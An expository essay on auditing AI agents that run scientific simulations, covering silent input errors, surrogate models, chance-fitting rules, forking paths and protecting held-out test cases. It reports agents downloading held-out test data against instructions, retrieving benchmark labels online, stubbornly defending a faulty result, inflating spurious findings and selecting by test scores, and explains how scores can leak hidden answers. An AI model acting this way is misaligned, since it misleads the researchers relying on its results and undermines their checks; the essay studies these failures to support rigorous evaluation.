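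Faults in the equations are harder to see in a picture. Song and colleagues asked models to write input files for MOOSE, a program that solves equations for heat, flow, stress and similar problems. Of the files that ran, 41% to 60% departed in at least one way from the problem an expert had specified, depending on the model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek V4 Flash), as did 68% of those from the newer GPT-6 Sol. In a subset that the researchers solved and compared, 56 of 63 faulty files changed the solution by more than 1%. The models had one attempt each, and the GPT models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so a full agent would probably do better.

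*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) calls such faults silent errors, because the run finishes and the output looks plausible. Its example, similar to the coarse pendulum, is a time step of 3 femtoseconds in a simulation of moving atoms, which corrupts the thermodynamics without causing a crash. Similarly, *LatticeMind* (2026) lists an outdated geometry file left over from an earlier run among the faults that can invalidate an otherwise reasonable DFT calculation.

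Asking the agent whether its setup is correct does not reliably reveal these errors. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes an agent that simulated a layer growing on a surface from methane gas. The agent's first version left out the factor that should slow the growth as the surface fills up. A later revision inverted the gas density, so the surface was 98.5% covered after half a second, about 200 times faster than expected. The run still converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balanced almost perfectly. When challenged about the speed, the agent defended the result all three times, with increasingly elaborate arguments.

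Comparing the input with a written specification works better. MOOSE input files list each term of the equations separately, so Song and colleagues wrote a program, with no language model, that reconstructs the equations from the file and compares them with the intended ones. Of 1,313 planted faults, it flagged 1,286 and reported the other 27 as unresolved. It also accepted all 962 files that they had reworded without changing the physics.

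The specification must not come from the agent's own reading of the task. When Song and colleagues used the model's reading as the reference, the model sometimes edited correct code to match its misunderstanding. When they used an expert's specification, the comparison helped all four tested models more than self-checking did. The entry the reviewer registered before the run can serve as this specification if it lists the equations, boundaries, starting conditions and settings. The reviewer should repeat the whole comparison after every repair, because an agent's correction can break parts of the input that already worked (*Reliability by Architecture*, 2026).

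Automatic checks can also be wrong. *Agentic programs as an emerging form of scientific software* (Lim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for building models of disordered crystals. One of its checks reported 160 defects in a chemically correct structure because it required every carbon atom to have the same number of neighbours, although the structure contained carbon in two different roles. A check therefore needs testing on sound inputs as well as faulty ones. Wang and colleagues tested the models that check DREAMS on 145 sound and faulty scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly objected to two sound scenarios and missed five faults.

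### Learned surrogates and circular confirmation

A surrogate is a model trained to imitate a slower simulation. Machine-learned potentials are surrogates for DFT, and particle physicists use surrogates for detector simulations. In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) estimate that detector surrogates run 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than a full simulation, which takes 1 to 10 seconds per collision. They warn that a surrogate may generate realistic individual events but get their overall statistics wrong, which could create a false discovery or hide a real one.

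A surrogate adds its own errors to those of the simulation it imitates. *Assessing the Transferability of General-Purpose Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Heterogeneous Catalysis* (Peuch, Whiteside and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 general-purpose potentials on problems from catalysis, including carbon monoxide on platinum. Because the aim was to measure how well the potentials imitate DFT, a potential counted as correct if it reproduced the binding site that DFT predicts. DFT predicts the wrong site for carbon monoxide on platinum, so a potential with a perfect score on that task would also be wrong. Many of the potentials didn't reproduce DFT's prediction.

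Scores on a popular benchmark of general materials barely predicted accuracy in catalysis. The potential that was most accurate for surface energies, with an error of 1.8%, had an average error of 30.7% over all the tests. Three potentials did well throughout, with average errors between 7.8% and 11.6%. Before using a potential to check a claim, a reviewer should therefore compare it with DFT on a sample of cases like those in the claim.

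Agreement between two surrogates is also weaker evidence than it looks. All but one of the 18 potentials were trained at least partly on the same three collections of DFT calculations, so they may share gaps as well as errors. An agent can have similar gaps if it has read mostly about the same well-studied materials. It would then tend to propose rules that hold for those materials and test them where the surrogate is most accurate, not on unusual cases.

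A check is circular when the same simulator both suggested the rule and confirms it. For example, an agent might notice a pattern in the energies from a machine-learned potential, and a reviewer might test the pattern on new compounds with the same potential. If the pattern holds, it is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it may still come from an error in the potential, which would also affect the new compounds. Takahara and Mizoguchi avoided this problem by asking their agent about energies under one particular potential, so calculations with that potential were the right test. Claiming that the rule holds for real crystals would require testing it with DFT at least, and with a method other than DFT if the energy differences were as small as those on platinum.

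A surrogate is more useful for testing an idea that did not come from the surrogate itself. The system of Lim and colleagues had to place oxygen and fluorine atoms in a crystal where each chromium atom has four neighbours. The agent inferred from the balance of charges and the name of the compound's chemical family that each group of four neighbours should contain exactly one fluorine. Random placement had broken this rule in 18 of 48 groups, and enforcing it lowered the energy by 34 meV per atom according to the surrogate, a machine-learned potential. Neither argument for the rule had used the potential's energies, so the result could have gone against the rule.

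### Auditing a constructed world

When a simulated world is invented rather than modeled on nature, its equations can't misdescribe nature. But the world may have properties its makers never intended, and then their answer key is wrong even though the simulation runs exactly as written.

Synthetic Universes, a September 2026 benchmark introduced in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026), has six families of tasks. Each family pairs a familiar law with an altered version, and Chauhan scores an agent's predictions separately from whether it recovered the altered law. In the Conservation family, the agent has to find a quantity that stays the same through a series of events. Separate runs of an agent based on Claude Code kept reporting s·v², which has the same form as kinetic energy if s is a mass and v a speed. Chauhan confirmed that s·v² was conserved to within numerical noise.

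The altered world was meant to make the familiar answer wrong, but it accidentally left a familiar answer that was right. Only two trials with the altered version had been graded, and neither counted as recovering the law. Those failures don't show whether the agent clings to familiar physics, because it had found a true regularity of the altered world. Chauhan kept the trials in the totals but stopped using the family as evidence about the agent's reasoning.

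Chauhan now requires two tests before the family can return. One checks that the intended conserved quantities are independent, meaning that the matrix of their gradients has full rank across the states in use, apart from known exceptions. The other takes a library of simple quantities that should not be conserved and confirms that each one changes in newly generated events. This second test would have caught the fault if the library had included s·v².

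Expert-written answers need the same care. Song and colleagues corrected 38 terms in 34 of their benchmark's 220 reference files while auditing it. If several independent agents give the same answer and it disagrees with the reference, the reviewer should test that answer in the simulation before marking it wrong.

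## Estimating how easily a wrong rule would fit by chance

Even when the simulation is accurate, some of the wrong rules an agent tries may fit every case by chance, and a reviewer can estimate how many.

Suppose a wrong rule passes any one case with probability p, and passing one case makes it no likelier to pass the next. It then passes all n cases with probability pⁿ. If the agent tries N wrong rules, the expected number that fit every case is

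N × pⁿ.

If 1,000 wrong rules each predict whether a compound is stable, and each is right half the time, about 16 of them (1,000/2⁶) will fit six out of six cases by chance. With 15 cases, the expected number falls to 0.03. A single wrong rule fixed in advance would pass five new cases by chance about 3% of the time (1/2⁵).

The probability that at least one wrong rule fits can't exceed the expected number of wrong rules that fit, so with 15 cases it is at most 3%. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses this result to describe situations in which learning from examples reliably works. The bound assumes that the cases are independent. It also doesn't cover a wrong rule that agrees with the right one on every case of the kind tested, because p is 1 for that rule.

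This estimate doesn't give the probability that the agent's rule is wrong, because that also depends on whether the agent tried the right rule. If it did, about 17 rules fit the six cases, and the reviewer can't tell from the data which is right. Otherwise, every rule that fits is wrong, even if only a few fit.

### How likely a wrong rule is to pass one case

The value of one half applies only when two outcomes are equally common and the wrong rule does no better than a coin toss. If 80% of the compounds in a family have rock-salt order, a rule that always answers "rock salt" passes six cases 26% of the time. A rule that is wrong about only one case in ten is even more likely to pass. The table shows how many cases it takes to bring the expected number of rules that pass by chance, out of 1,000, below 0.05.

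| Chance of passing one case | Example | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A number that must fall in a twentieth of the plausible range | 4 |
| 0.5 | Two equally common outcomes | 15 |
| 0.8 | Always giving an answer that is right 80% of the time | 45 |
| 0.9 | A rule that is wrong about one case in ten | 94 |

In general, the reviewer needs at least

n = ln(N/δ) / ln(1/p)

cases, where δ is the largest expected number of lucky rules the reviewer will accept. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of lecture notes, derives a simpler and somewhat stricter version, ln(N/δ)/(1 − p). The requirement grows slowly with the number of rules. Trying a million rules instead of 1,000 raises it from 15 two-way cases to 25.

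For a numerical prediction, p is roughly the width of the accepted range divided by the width of the range that wrong rules might plausibly have predicted. A tolerance of ±1% on the time for ten swings of the one-metre pendulum gives an accepted range 0.4 seconds wide. If wrong rules might have predicted anything from 16 to 24 seconds, p is 0.05, and the expected number of wrong rules out of 1,000 that would fit three such cases is about 0.1. The plausible range is a judgement, and setting it too wide makes p too small, so the rule looks better supported than it is. With a range of 18 to 22 seconds, p doubles and the expected number rises to 1.

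### Why the estimate is usually too low

The pendulum calculation wrongly treats the three cases as independent. The true times at 5, 10 and 15 degrees differ by only 0.08 seconds, so almost any smooth rule that passes at 5 degrees also passes at the other two. The three releases count as little more than one case, and with p at 0.05 the expected number of wrong rules that pass by chance is closer to 50 than to 0.1. Compounds that differ only by swapping one element for a similar one raise the same problem.

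Fitting an adjustable parameter amounts to trying many rules and keeping the one that fits best. A straight line has two parameters and can pass through any two points, so those points don't test it. As a rough correction, the reviewer can subtract the number of fitted parameters from n, the number of cases. Five cases then provide only two real tests of a formula with three fitted parameters. Cutoffs, exclusions and exceptions also count as parameters, although they rarely appear in the formula.

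The estimate also assumes that the agent wrote its rules without looking at the outcomes. However, an agent that sees its rule fail on the fourth case can add a condition that fixes that case. This adds one attempt to the log, but that attempt was certain to pass.

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant effect in 54% to 98% of the datasets, instead of the expected 5%. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%. An earlier study by He and colleagues found a rate of only 11.1% on randomized experiments, probably because its models had to estimate one specified effect and couldn't choose what to test. The request for a compelling finding also matters, so a reviewer should read the prompt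 along with the results.

Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this didn't solve the problem, because the list of tests an agent corrects for also depends on what it saw in the data.

The number of rules in the log gives a lower bound on how easily a wrong rule would fit by chance. For an upper bound, the reviewer has to set N to the number of rules the agent could have returned, whether or not it tried them. One way is to count all the rules of the same length. If writing a rule down takes b yes-or-no choices, there are 2ᵇ such rules, and about 2ᵇ⁻ⁿ of them will by chance fit n cases with two possible outcomes each. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents this as a form of Occam's razor, because a short rule that fits many cases is unlikely to do so by chance.

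For example, an agent that picks two of 13 properties and decides whether each must be high or low is choosing among 312 rules. With ten independent cases that each have two equally likely outcomes, the expected number of rules that fit every case by chance is about 0.3. This estimate requires a list of properties fixed before the agent sees the outcomes, because an agent that invents a property afterwards can make almost any rule short.

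### Counting attempts from the logs

A register of hypotheses is a good place to start counting attempts, but most attempts happen inside the agent's code. Many agents use symbolic regression, which searches for a formula by combining variables and mathematical operations. One call can test thousands of formulas.

*Discovering Physically Interpretable Mathematical Expression for Predicting CO2 Adsorption in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) shows how to count the formulas a search tries. The number of evaluations is the number of generations times the number of formulas per generation, times the number of settings for the operations, random seeds and starting depths. Different settings often lead to the same formula, so the study rewrote its results in a standard form and merged the duplicates, leaving 2,641 unique formulas. A reviewer wants the number of distinct formulas that the search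 compared with the data, including those it discarded. That number lies between the two counts.

Choosing which variables to include also adds attempts. *Ranking Prompt–Plateau Correlations in Gamma-Ray Bursts with Symbolic Regression* (2026) started with 13 burst features and allowed up to three in a formula. That gives 13 + 78 + 286 = 377 separate searches, each of which can return several formulas.

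Other agents fit their models one at a time, which makes the models easier to count. In the experiment in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and then chose one to report. Over 160 runs, the agents fitted 16,000 models and reported 160.

A reviewer should also count abandoned runs and the requests made along the way. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that analyse A/B tests, which compare versions of a product. The team now audits completed sessions for searches across measures or time periods, exclusions added afterwards, and experiments extended after someone saw the results. The same checks suit a simulation, where extending an experiment means adding runs instead of days.

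Even a complete log leaves out the rules the model dismissed without writing down and whatever it learned about the system in training.

### Rerunning the search on shuffled outcomes

A reviewer can also measure the chance rate directly, without estimating N and p. The reviewer keeps the conditions of every case but shuffles the outcomes among them, which breaks any real connection between conditions and outcomes. A fresh agent then searches the shuffled data with the same prompt, tools and budget, and the reviewer records how well its best rule fits. Suppose the reviewer repeats this for 99 shuffles, and 3 of the searches produce a rule that fits at least as well as the original. The estimated chance rate is then 4/100, or 4%, because the original search is included in both counts.

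The reviewer must repeat the whole search, not only the final fit. The gamma-ray study tested its selected formulas on 100 random splits of the data, but warned that this did not validate the discovery because it did not rerun the search. The original search had used all the data to select those formulas, including the data later used to test them in each split.

*All-relevant feature selection using multidimensional filters with exhaustive search* (2017) includes a complete test of this kind. Its search examined variables singly, in pairs and in threes, and correctly selected none when the outcome was purely random. *KANEL* (2026), which describes models for finding promising drug molecules, used a partial version that randomized half the labels. One model's score fell from 0.91 to 0.67 on a standard measure where guessing scores 0.5. The fall suggests that the model had found a real pattern,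 but 0.67 is not the score to expect by chance, because half the labels still carried information.

Running an agent a hundred times is now affordable. In Miao and colleagues' study, one analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so 99 shuffled searches would cost roughly $170 and could run in parallel.

Shuffling can't show a very low chance rate when there are few cases. If six cases have two possible outcomes and each outcome occurs three times, there are only 20 arrangements, so even a perfect fit can't show a chance rate below 5%. If neighbouring cases resemble one another, shuffling destroys the resemblance and can make the original fit look more impressive than it is. An agent may also notice that the shuffled data look odd and search them differently. A good result only shows that the conditions and outcomes are related, not that the agent has found the right relation.

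Gunsilius and colleagues propose another method for statistical claims, which leaves the outcomes in place. They rerun the agent on random subsets of the data and check whether it chooses the same analysis more often when that analysis happens to look favourable. The reported p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, is then multiplied by

λ = (rate of choosing the analysis on favourable subsets) / (overall rate of choosing it).

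If λ is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings back to about 5%. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when it looked favourable, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. The method needs enough independent cases to draw subsets from, so it suits large datasets better than a rule based on six simulations. It also relies on agents to describe their own analyses accurately.

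### Circular analysis, hypothesising after the results, and forking paths

Circular analysis means using the same data to choose the details of an analysis and to measure how well it works. An agent does this when it discards compounds that break its rule as outliers and then reports the rule's accuracy on the rest. In the product experiments described above, agents recommended removing readings from unfavourable days. One experimenter asked an agent to look for valid reasons to remove a date, which leads to the same search as asking for a better result.

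Hypothesising after the results are known means presenting an idea that came from the results as if it had come before them. An agent can easily do this without meaning to mislead, because it writes the report after seeing all its results. The report then goes from question to hypothesis to test, even if the log records a different order.

An agent can also change its conclusion without changing its analyses much. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two coding agents were told to pick, from several defensible approaches, the result closest to a given hypothesis. For one agent, the share of estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, within the margin of uncertainty, yet its verdict on the hypothesis reversed. A rule for reaching the verdict, written before the run, would have revealed this change, which counting the analyses would have missed.

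The garden of forking paths is harder to see, because the agent may run only one analysis but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. For example, an agent studying the minimum wage might notice a larger effect among teenagers than adults in the data and test only teenagers. The log would show one test, although the agent had effectively chosen between two.

Miao and colleagues showed these paths by giving agents the same survey data but opposite beliefs about immigration. An agent with anti-immigration views found that immigration was associated with lower support for the welfare state and treated this as a consistent result. An agent with pro-immigration views found essentially the same association, but suspected that differences between countries were responsible and adjusted for them. Both choices are defensible. The two groups of agents reported nearly identical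 effects in the first round, but the effects they reported diverged over the next nine.

The opposite conclusions persisted when the researchers used randomization to break the link between immigration and attitudes, although the gap shrank from 0.020 to 0.008. The agents mostly ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but runs with GPT-5.4 gave similar gaps. Reviewing the reports would not have exposed the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them, and a majority of each human expert panel agreed for 78% of a sample.

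One remedy is to fix the choices before anyone sees their results. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which reanalysed 324 papers, an agent had to settle the full list of alternative analyses before any agent could estimate one. The agents that prepared the data were not allowed to relate the outcome to the supposed cause. A reviewer could make an agent list its candidate rules and exclusions before it sees any simulated outcomes.

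### The Titius–Bode rule

Astronomers met most of these problems long before there were agents. In 1766 Johann Titius described a pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, which Johann Bode made famous after 1772. In astronomical units, where the Earth's distance is 1, the distance is

0.4 + 0.15 × 2ⁱ,

with i = 1 for Venus, 2 for the Earth and so on outwards. Position 4, between Mars and Jupiter, was empty.

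| Body | Year of discovery, if after 1766 | Rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | | 10.0 | 9.58 |
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.22 |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.07 |

The Titius-Bode rule already made an exception for Mercury, which fits only if the index i is set to minus infinity, removing the formula's second term. Hayes and Tremaine (1997) point out in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* that the only reason for this choice is that it fits better. But Uranus and Ceres were not used to form the rule, and both came within about 2% of its predictions. Neptune, discovered later, is much closer to the Sun than the rule predicts.

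The rule missed some of the original planets by about 5%, so it is fair to count a prediction within 5% as a hit. Suppose Uranus could have been anywhere from 1.4 to 3.4 times as far out as Saturn, which covers the steps between neighbouring planets known at the time, and Ceres anywhere between Mars and Jupiter. If equal ratios of distance are equally likely, the probability of a hit by chance is about 11% for Uranus and 8% for Ceres, or about 1% for both. The two successes therefore look more convincing than passing five two-way cases, but the rule still failed on the next planet.

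The 1% figure assumes that planets could be anywhere in those ranges, and the result depends heavily on that. According to Hayes and Tremaine, Good compared the rule with random spacing in 1969 and found a factor of 300 to 700 in favour of a real law. Two years later, Efron compared it with a pattern in which the gaps between planets simply grow outwards, and the factor dropped to 8/5. Conway and Zelenka got a factor of about 1 in 1988.

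Hayes and Tremaine objected that growing gaps had no basis in physics. They instead generated random systems of nine planets and rejected those whose planets were too close together to have stable orbits. They then fitted a general version of the rule, a + bcⁱ, to 4,096 systems for each of several spacing requirements. Each fit could ignore up to three planets and insert one gap, as astronomers had allowed when fitting the rule to our own solar system. This made 260 trial fits per system.

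With no gaps allowed, between 15% and 70% of the random systems fitted the rule better than the Solar System did. With one gap and three ignored planets, the Solar System did much better than the random systems, but Hayes and Tremaine attribute this to exceptions that astronomers had designed to fit the Solar System. They conclude that the rule's success means only that stable planetary systems tend to be regularly spaced.

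Planets can be regularly spaced without the Titius-Bode formula being a law, so later work on planets around other stars is less of a contradiction than it first appears. *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications* (2020) fitted 900 random systems and concluded that the real systems obeying such a relation are not random, because their planets influence one another. *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023) also compared real systems with 4,000 random ones, and noted that random systems with realistic constraints fit better than purely random ones. An agent's rule may likewise pass new cases because it roughly follows some weaker regularity.

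### Whether prediction counts for more than accommodation

The discoveries of Uranus and Ceres made the rule famous, although it had fitted the six previously known planets about equally well. Philosophers call building a theory to fit known facts accommodation, and they disagree about whether a fact the theory predicted should count for more than one it accommodated. Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, traces the dispute to William Whewell, who thought true theories should predict as well as explain, and John Maynard Keynes, who called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary".

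Lipton rejects an analogy that seems to favour prediction over fitting known data. In it, one boy hits a target on a barn with an arrow, while another shoots first and paints the target around his arrow. Lipton objects that this is a way to assess the archer's skill instead of the theory. If the known data had been different, they would have refuted the finished theory just as surely as a failed prediction would.

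He finds two better arguments. First, a scientist can choose which predictions to check, and so can pick precise and varied ones. Second, a scientist who knows the answer may complicate a theory to reach it, perhaps without noticing. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't do this, much as a doctor in a double-blind trial can't favour the patients who received the drug.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that a theory that fits the data too closely has also fitted the errors in them. Fitting known data is a fault only if the method doesn't guard against this. One guard is Akaike's criterion, which scores a model by taking the logarithm of the data's probability under the model's best-fitting version and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*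 (2018) explains that, on their view, it doesn't matter whether a theory predicted the data or was fitted to them if one can compare these scores directly, but it does when one can't see how the theory was constructed.

In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), John Worrall argues that how well data support a theory depends on whether the theory needed them to fix one of its parameters, not on when the data were found. Suppose a physicist uses the bright and dark bands from a sodium lamp to calculate the wavelength of its light. The bands then support that value only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave. But if the same value correctly predicts the result of another experiment, that result supports the wave theory itself. Old facts can support a theory in this way too. Astronomers knew about the slow drift of Mercury's orbit well before general relativity, but by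 the usual account Einstein didn't use it to build the theory.

Fitting known data can still be evidence for a claim. The encyclopedia gives Deborah Mayo's example of calculating a class's average test score from the students' marks. The average comes entirely from those marks, but a wrong average could hardly fit them.

The chance-fit formula helps explain why both sides are partly right. A rule fixed before the test has N = 1, while a rule chosen to fit the data has an N equal to the number of rules the search could have returned. If N is known and small, old data can be strong evidence, because how the rule was selected matters more than when the data arrived. For example, the chance that at least one of ten rules written down beforehand would fit 15 two-way cases by luck is 0.03%, compared with 3% for one rule and five fresh cases.

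Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that old data have an advantage because nobody can have falsified them to suit a hypothesis that didn't exist yet. The argument also applies to an agent that runs its own simulations, since it can't have adjusted earlier runs to favour a rule it hadn't thought of.

With an agent, however, N is usually large and hard to determine, so testing the rule on fresh cases is more practical. Once the rule is fixed, N becomes the number of rules the reviewer tests. That number still matters. If agents submit 30 wrong rules and the reviewer tests each on five fresh cases with two possible outcomes, about one rule will pass by chance.

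## Keeping the test cases out of the agent's search

Fresh cases are a clean test only while their outcomes stay out of the agent's search. A test is protected if the search could neither see its evidence nor query it repeatedly. Outcomes can reach the search in several ways, even if the agent never opens a forbidden file.

### How fresh cases stop being fresh

Sometimes the agent reads the answers. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that investigates a dataset over many rounds, with one hypothesis per round. One of its tasks was to predict how mutations change a protein's function, using ProteinGym, a public collection of 217 experiments. During a run without human guidance, the agent downloaded the held-out test data against its instructions. Queen and colleagues excluded a rival system, Kosmos, from the comparison on this task because it had retrieved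 the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet.

An agent can also learn the answers from its scores. Suppose it knows which five compounds a reviewer has withheld, but not which of two possible orderings each one has. If the reviewer reports how many predictions were right, the agent can change one prediction at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. Five submissions are enough to work out all five orderings, and the agent can then add whatever exceptions its rule needs to pass. If the reviewer reports which predictions were wrong, one submission is enough.

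Ordinary data analysis can unintentionally have the same effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst working on pure noise. The data had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no rule could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. A simple vote among 500 of these attributes classified over 63% of the held-out examples correctly.

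About 500 of the 10,000 useless attributes should pass both checks by luck. Each has an accidental correlation of only about 0.015 with the held-out labels, but the analyst has selected attributes whose correlations all have the sign that helps the classifier, so together they raise its held-out accuracy from 50% to 63%.

Reporting the best of many runs also inflates the score. Suppose ten rules are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If a reviewer scores all ten on the same 50 cases, the best score will average about 88%. On new cases, the winning rule would average 80%.

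In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for this kind of selection in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take machine-learning projects from idea to paper. They took five candidate experiments from each project, which ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so the candidate that did best on the training and validation data had the worst test score. If the systems had ignored the test scores, their choices should have stayed the same.

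| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

In both systems, the step that selects an experiment could see the test scores, though Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had trained on the test data. Both systems are now old, but a stronger model wouldn't necessarily remove this fault. Even a careful researcher who saw the scores would hesitate to choose a candidate with a terrible one, and that hesitation is enough to make the test part of the search. The remedy is to withhold the test scores from the selection step.

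### Separating guidance from the verdict

An agent needs some feedback to search, so the reviewer should let it use one set of cases for guidance and keep another for testing the mechanisms it proposes. In *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare this with fuzz testing, a way of finding bugs by feeding software large numbers of altered inputs. Most inputs reveal no bug, so a modern fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reached and builds on the inputs that reached new parts. This record, called coverage, guides the search, but only a crash or a failed safety check counts as a bug. He, Wang and colleagues note that coverage correlates with finding bugs, but the fuzzer with the most coverage doesn't necessarily find the most bugs.

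When an agent proposes a physical rule, the rule's fit to the cases that suggested it can guide the search, but the rule is judged on cases the agent did not use in that search.

Agents on MLE-bench, a set of past machine-learning competitions, usually submit the attempt with the best validation score, which may not be the one with the best test score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Toledo and colleagues that choosing by test score instead would have raised the share of runs winning a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. That overstates the possible gain from better selection, because the attempt with the best test score may have been lucky on the test. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports a gap of 6.8 percentile points for newer agents that chose the best of many attempts, and attributes part of it to unavoidable noise.

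Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried to close the gap by dividing the labelled data. Agents trained on 80%, a separate program scored their attempts on another 10% to guide the search, and the last 10% was used to choose which attempt to submit. The agents saw scores but never the labels used to compute them. With this split, the average rank rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. When the agents made their own splits and reported their own scores, it stayed at about the 56th or 57th.

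Most of the benefit seems to have come from scoring every attempt the same way, outside the agent's control. Choosing the final attempt with the last 10% instead of the 10% used during the search made little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier losses more to inconsistent scoring, including lucky splits and bugs, than to memorised data. But a rule that rests on six simulations leaves much more room for luck than these competitions do. The final result had to come from the competition's own test data, because the last 10% had already been used to select the winner.

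### Hiding cases from an agent that has the simulator

The ProteinGym download shows that telling an agent not to look at the test cases is not enough. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) kept the validation examples out of the agent's workspace. The agent could submit a model to a scoring program, which returned only the permitted answer.

An agent that can run the simulator can compute a hidden outcome if it knows the conditions, so the conditions need to be hidden too. For example, hiding a file of pendulum periods doesn't help if the agent knows that the test angles are 40, 60 and 90 degrees. It is safest for the reviewer to choose the test cases after the agent has submitted its final rule, and to run them where the agent has no access. The reviewer should then search the logs for any runs the agent made at the same or nearly the same conditions.

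None of this hides outcomes that the model learned in training, but new compounds or newly generated conditions reduce that risk.

### Limiting what each answer reveals

A reviewer who lets an agent resubmit after a failure should return only "pass" or "fail". A single wrong rule has about a 3.1% chance of passing five cases with two possible outcomes each. If the agent may submit ten rules and stops at the first pass, the chance that a wrong one passes is at most ten times that, or 31%. With nine cases, it is at most 2%. This works because the agent has seen only failures before each new attempt, so it has learned very little about the hidden outcomes.

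Dwork and colleagues prove a general bound. If everything the agent has learned from the hidden cases amounts to k yes-or-no answers, the chance that its next result is misleading grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. Ten detailed answers can therefore increase that chance far more than ten failures in a row can.

They also devised the reusable holdout, which can answer many more questions. The agent works freely on its own training data and submits a quantity to check, such as the share of cases its rule gets right. A program calculates that share on both the training data and the hidden data. If the two figures differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training figure, so the agent learns only that its figure is close to the hidden-data figure. Otherwise, the program returns the hidden-data figure with random noise added. It stops answering after a fixed number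 of disagreements.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer given before the budget runs out is within τ of the true value. For m questions and a budget of B disagreements, the required number of hidden cases grows no faster than

B × ln(m/β)/τ².

For large budgets, the number of hidden cases required grows more like √B. It grows only logarithmically with m, so extra questions that pass the check add little, and the main limit is the number of disagreements. *The Generic Holdout* compares how many questions n hidden cases can support. The number grows exponentially with n if the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, but only in proportion to n if the analyst reacts to each answer. The reusable holdout raises the latter to about n², which matches the √B growth in the worst case, where every question uses up some of the budget.

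When Dwork and colleagues repeated the noise experiment with the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%, within the 4-point threshold. In another experiment, where 20 of the attributes carried real information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The guarantee assumes that all cases come independently from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a new regime. A reusable holdout of pendulum releases between 5 and 15 degrees would keep confirming that the period is constant to within 1%. The proof is also very conservative. For 100 questions, a budget of five, answers within 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, its constants require about seven million hidden cases. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiments and say that those in the proof aren't meant for direct use.

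A simpler method is to tell the agent only whether each attempt beats its best so far. Bertran and colleagues tested this on eight machine-learning tasks with agents running on Claude Opus, and the agents did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw exact scores. The cap was 50 submissions and seven improvements. The error in a score is then, with high probability, at most

√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)),

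where N is the number of possible histories of answers and δ is the allowed chance of a larger error. With 5,000 hidden cases, this comes to 4.7 percentage points at the seventh improvement. With 100 cases it would be 33 points, too wide to be useful. A reviewer with a handful of simulations is better off using each hidden case once.

The agents in that study didn't overfit in ordinary use, even when given exact scores. They did when the researchers gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score whatever it took. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out result. Bertran and colleagues exposed this by giving a fresh agent the training data and a summary of the method in at most 128 tokens (word fragments). A summary that short can convey a good method but has little room for the peculiarities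 of particular test cases. The fresh agent failed to reproduce the validation result at each of those 38 checkpoints and at only 6 of the other 64.

### Logging access and replacing used cases

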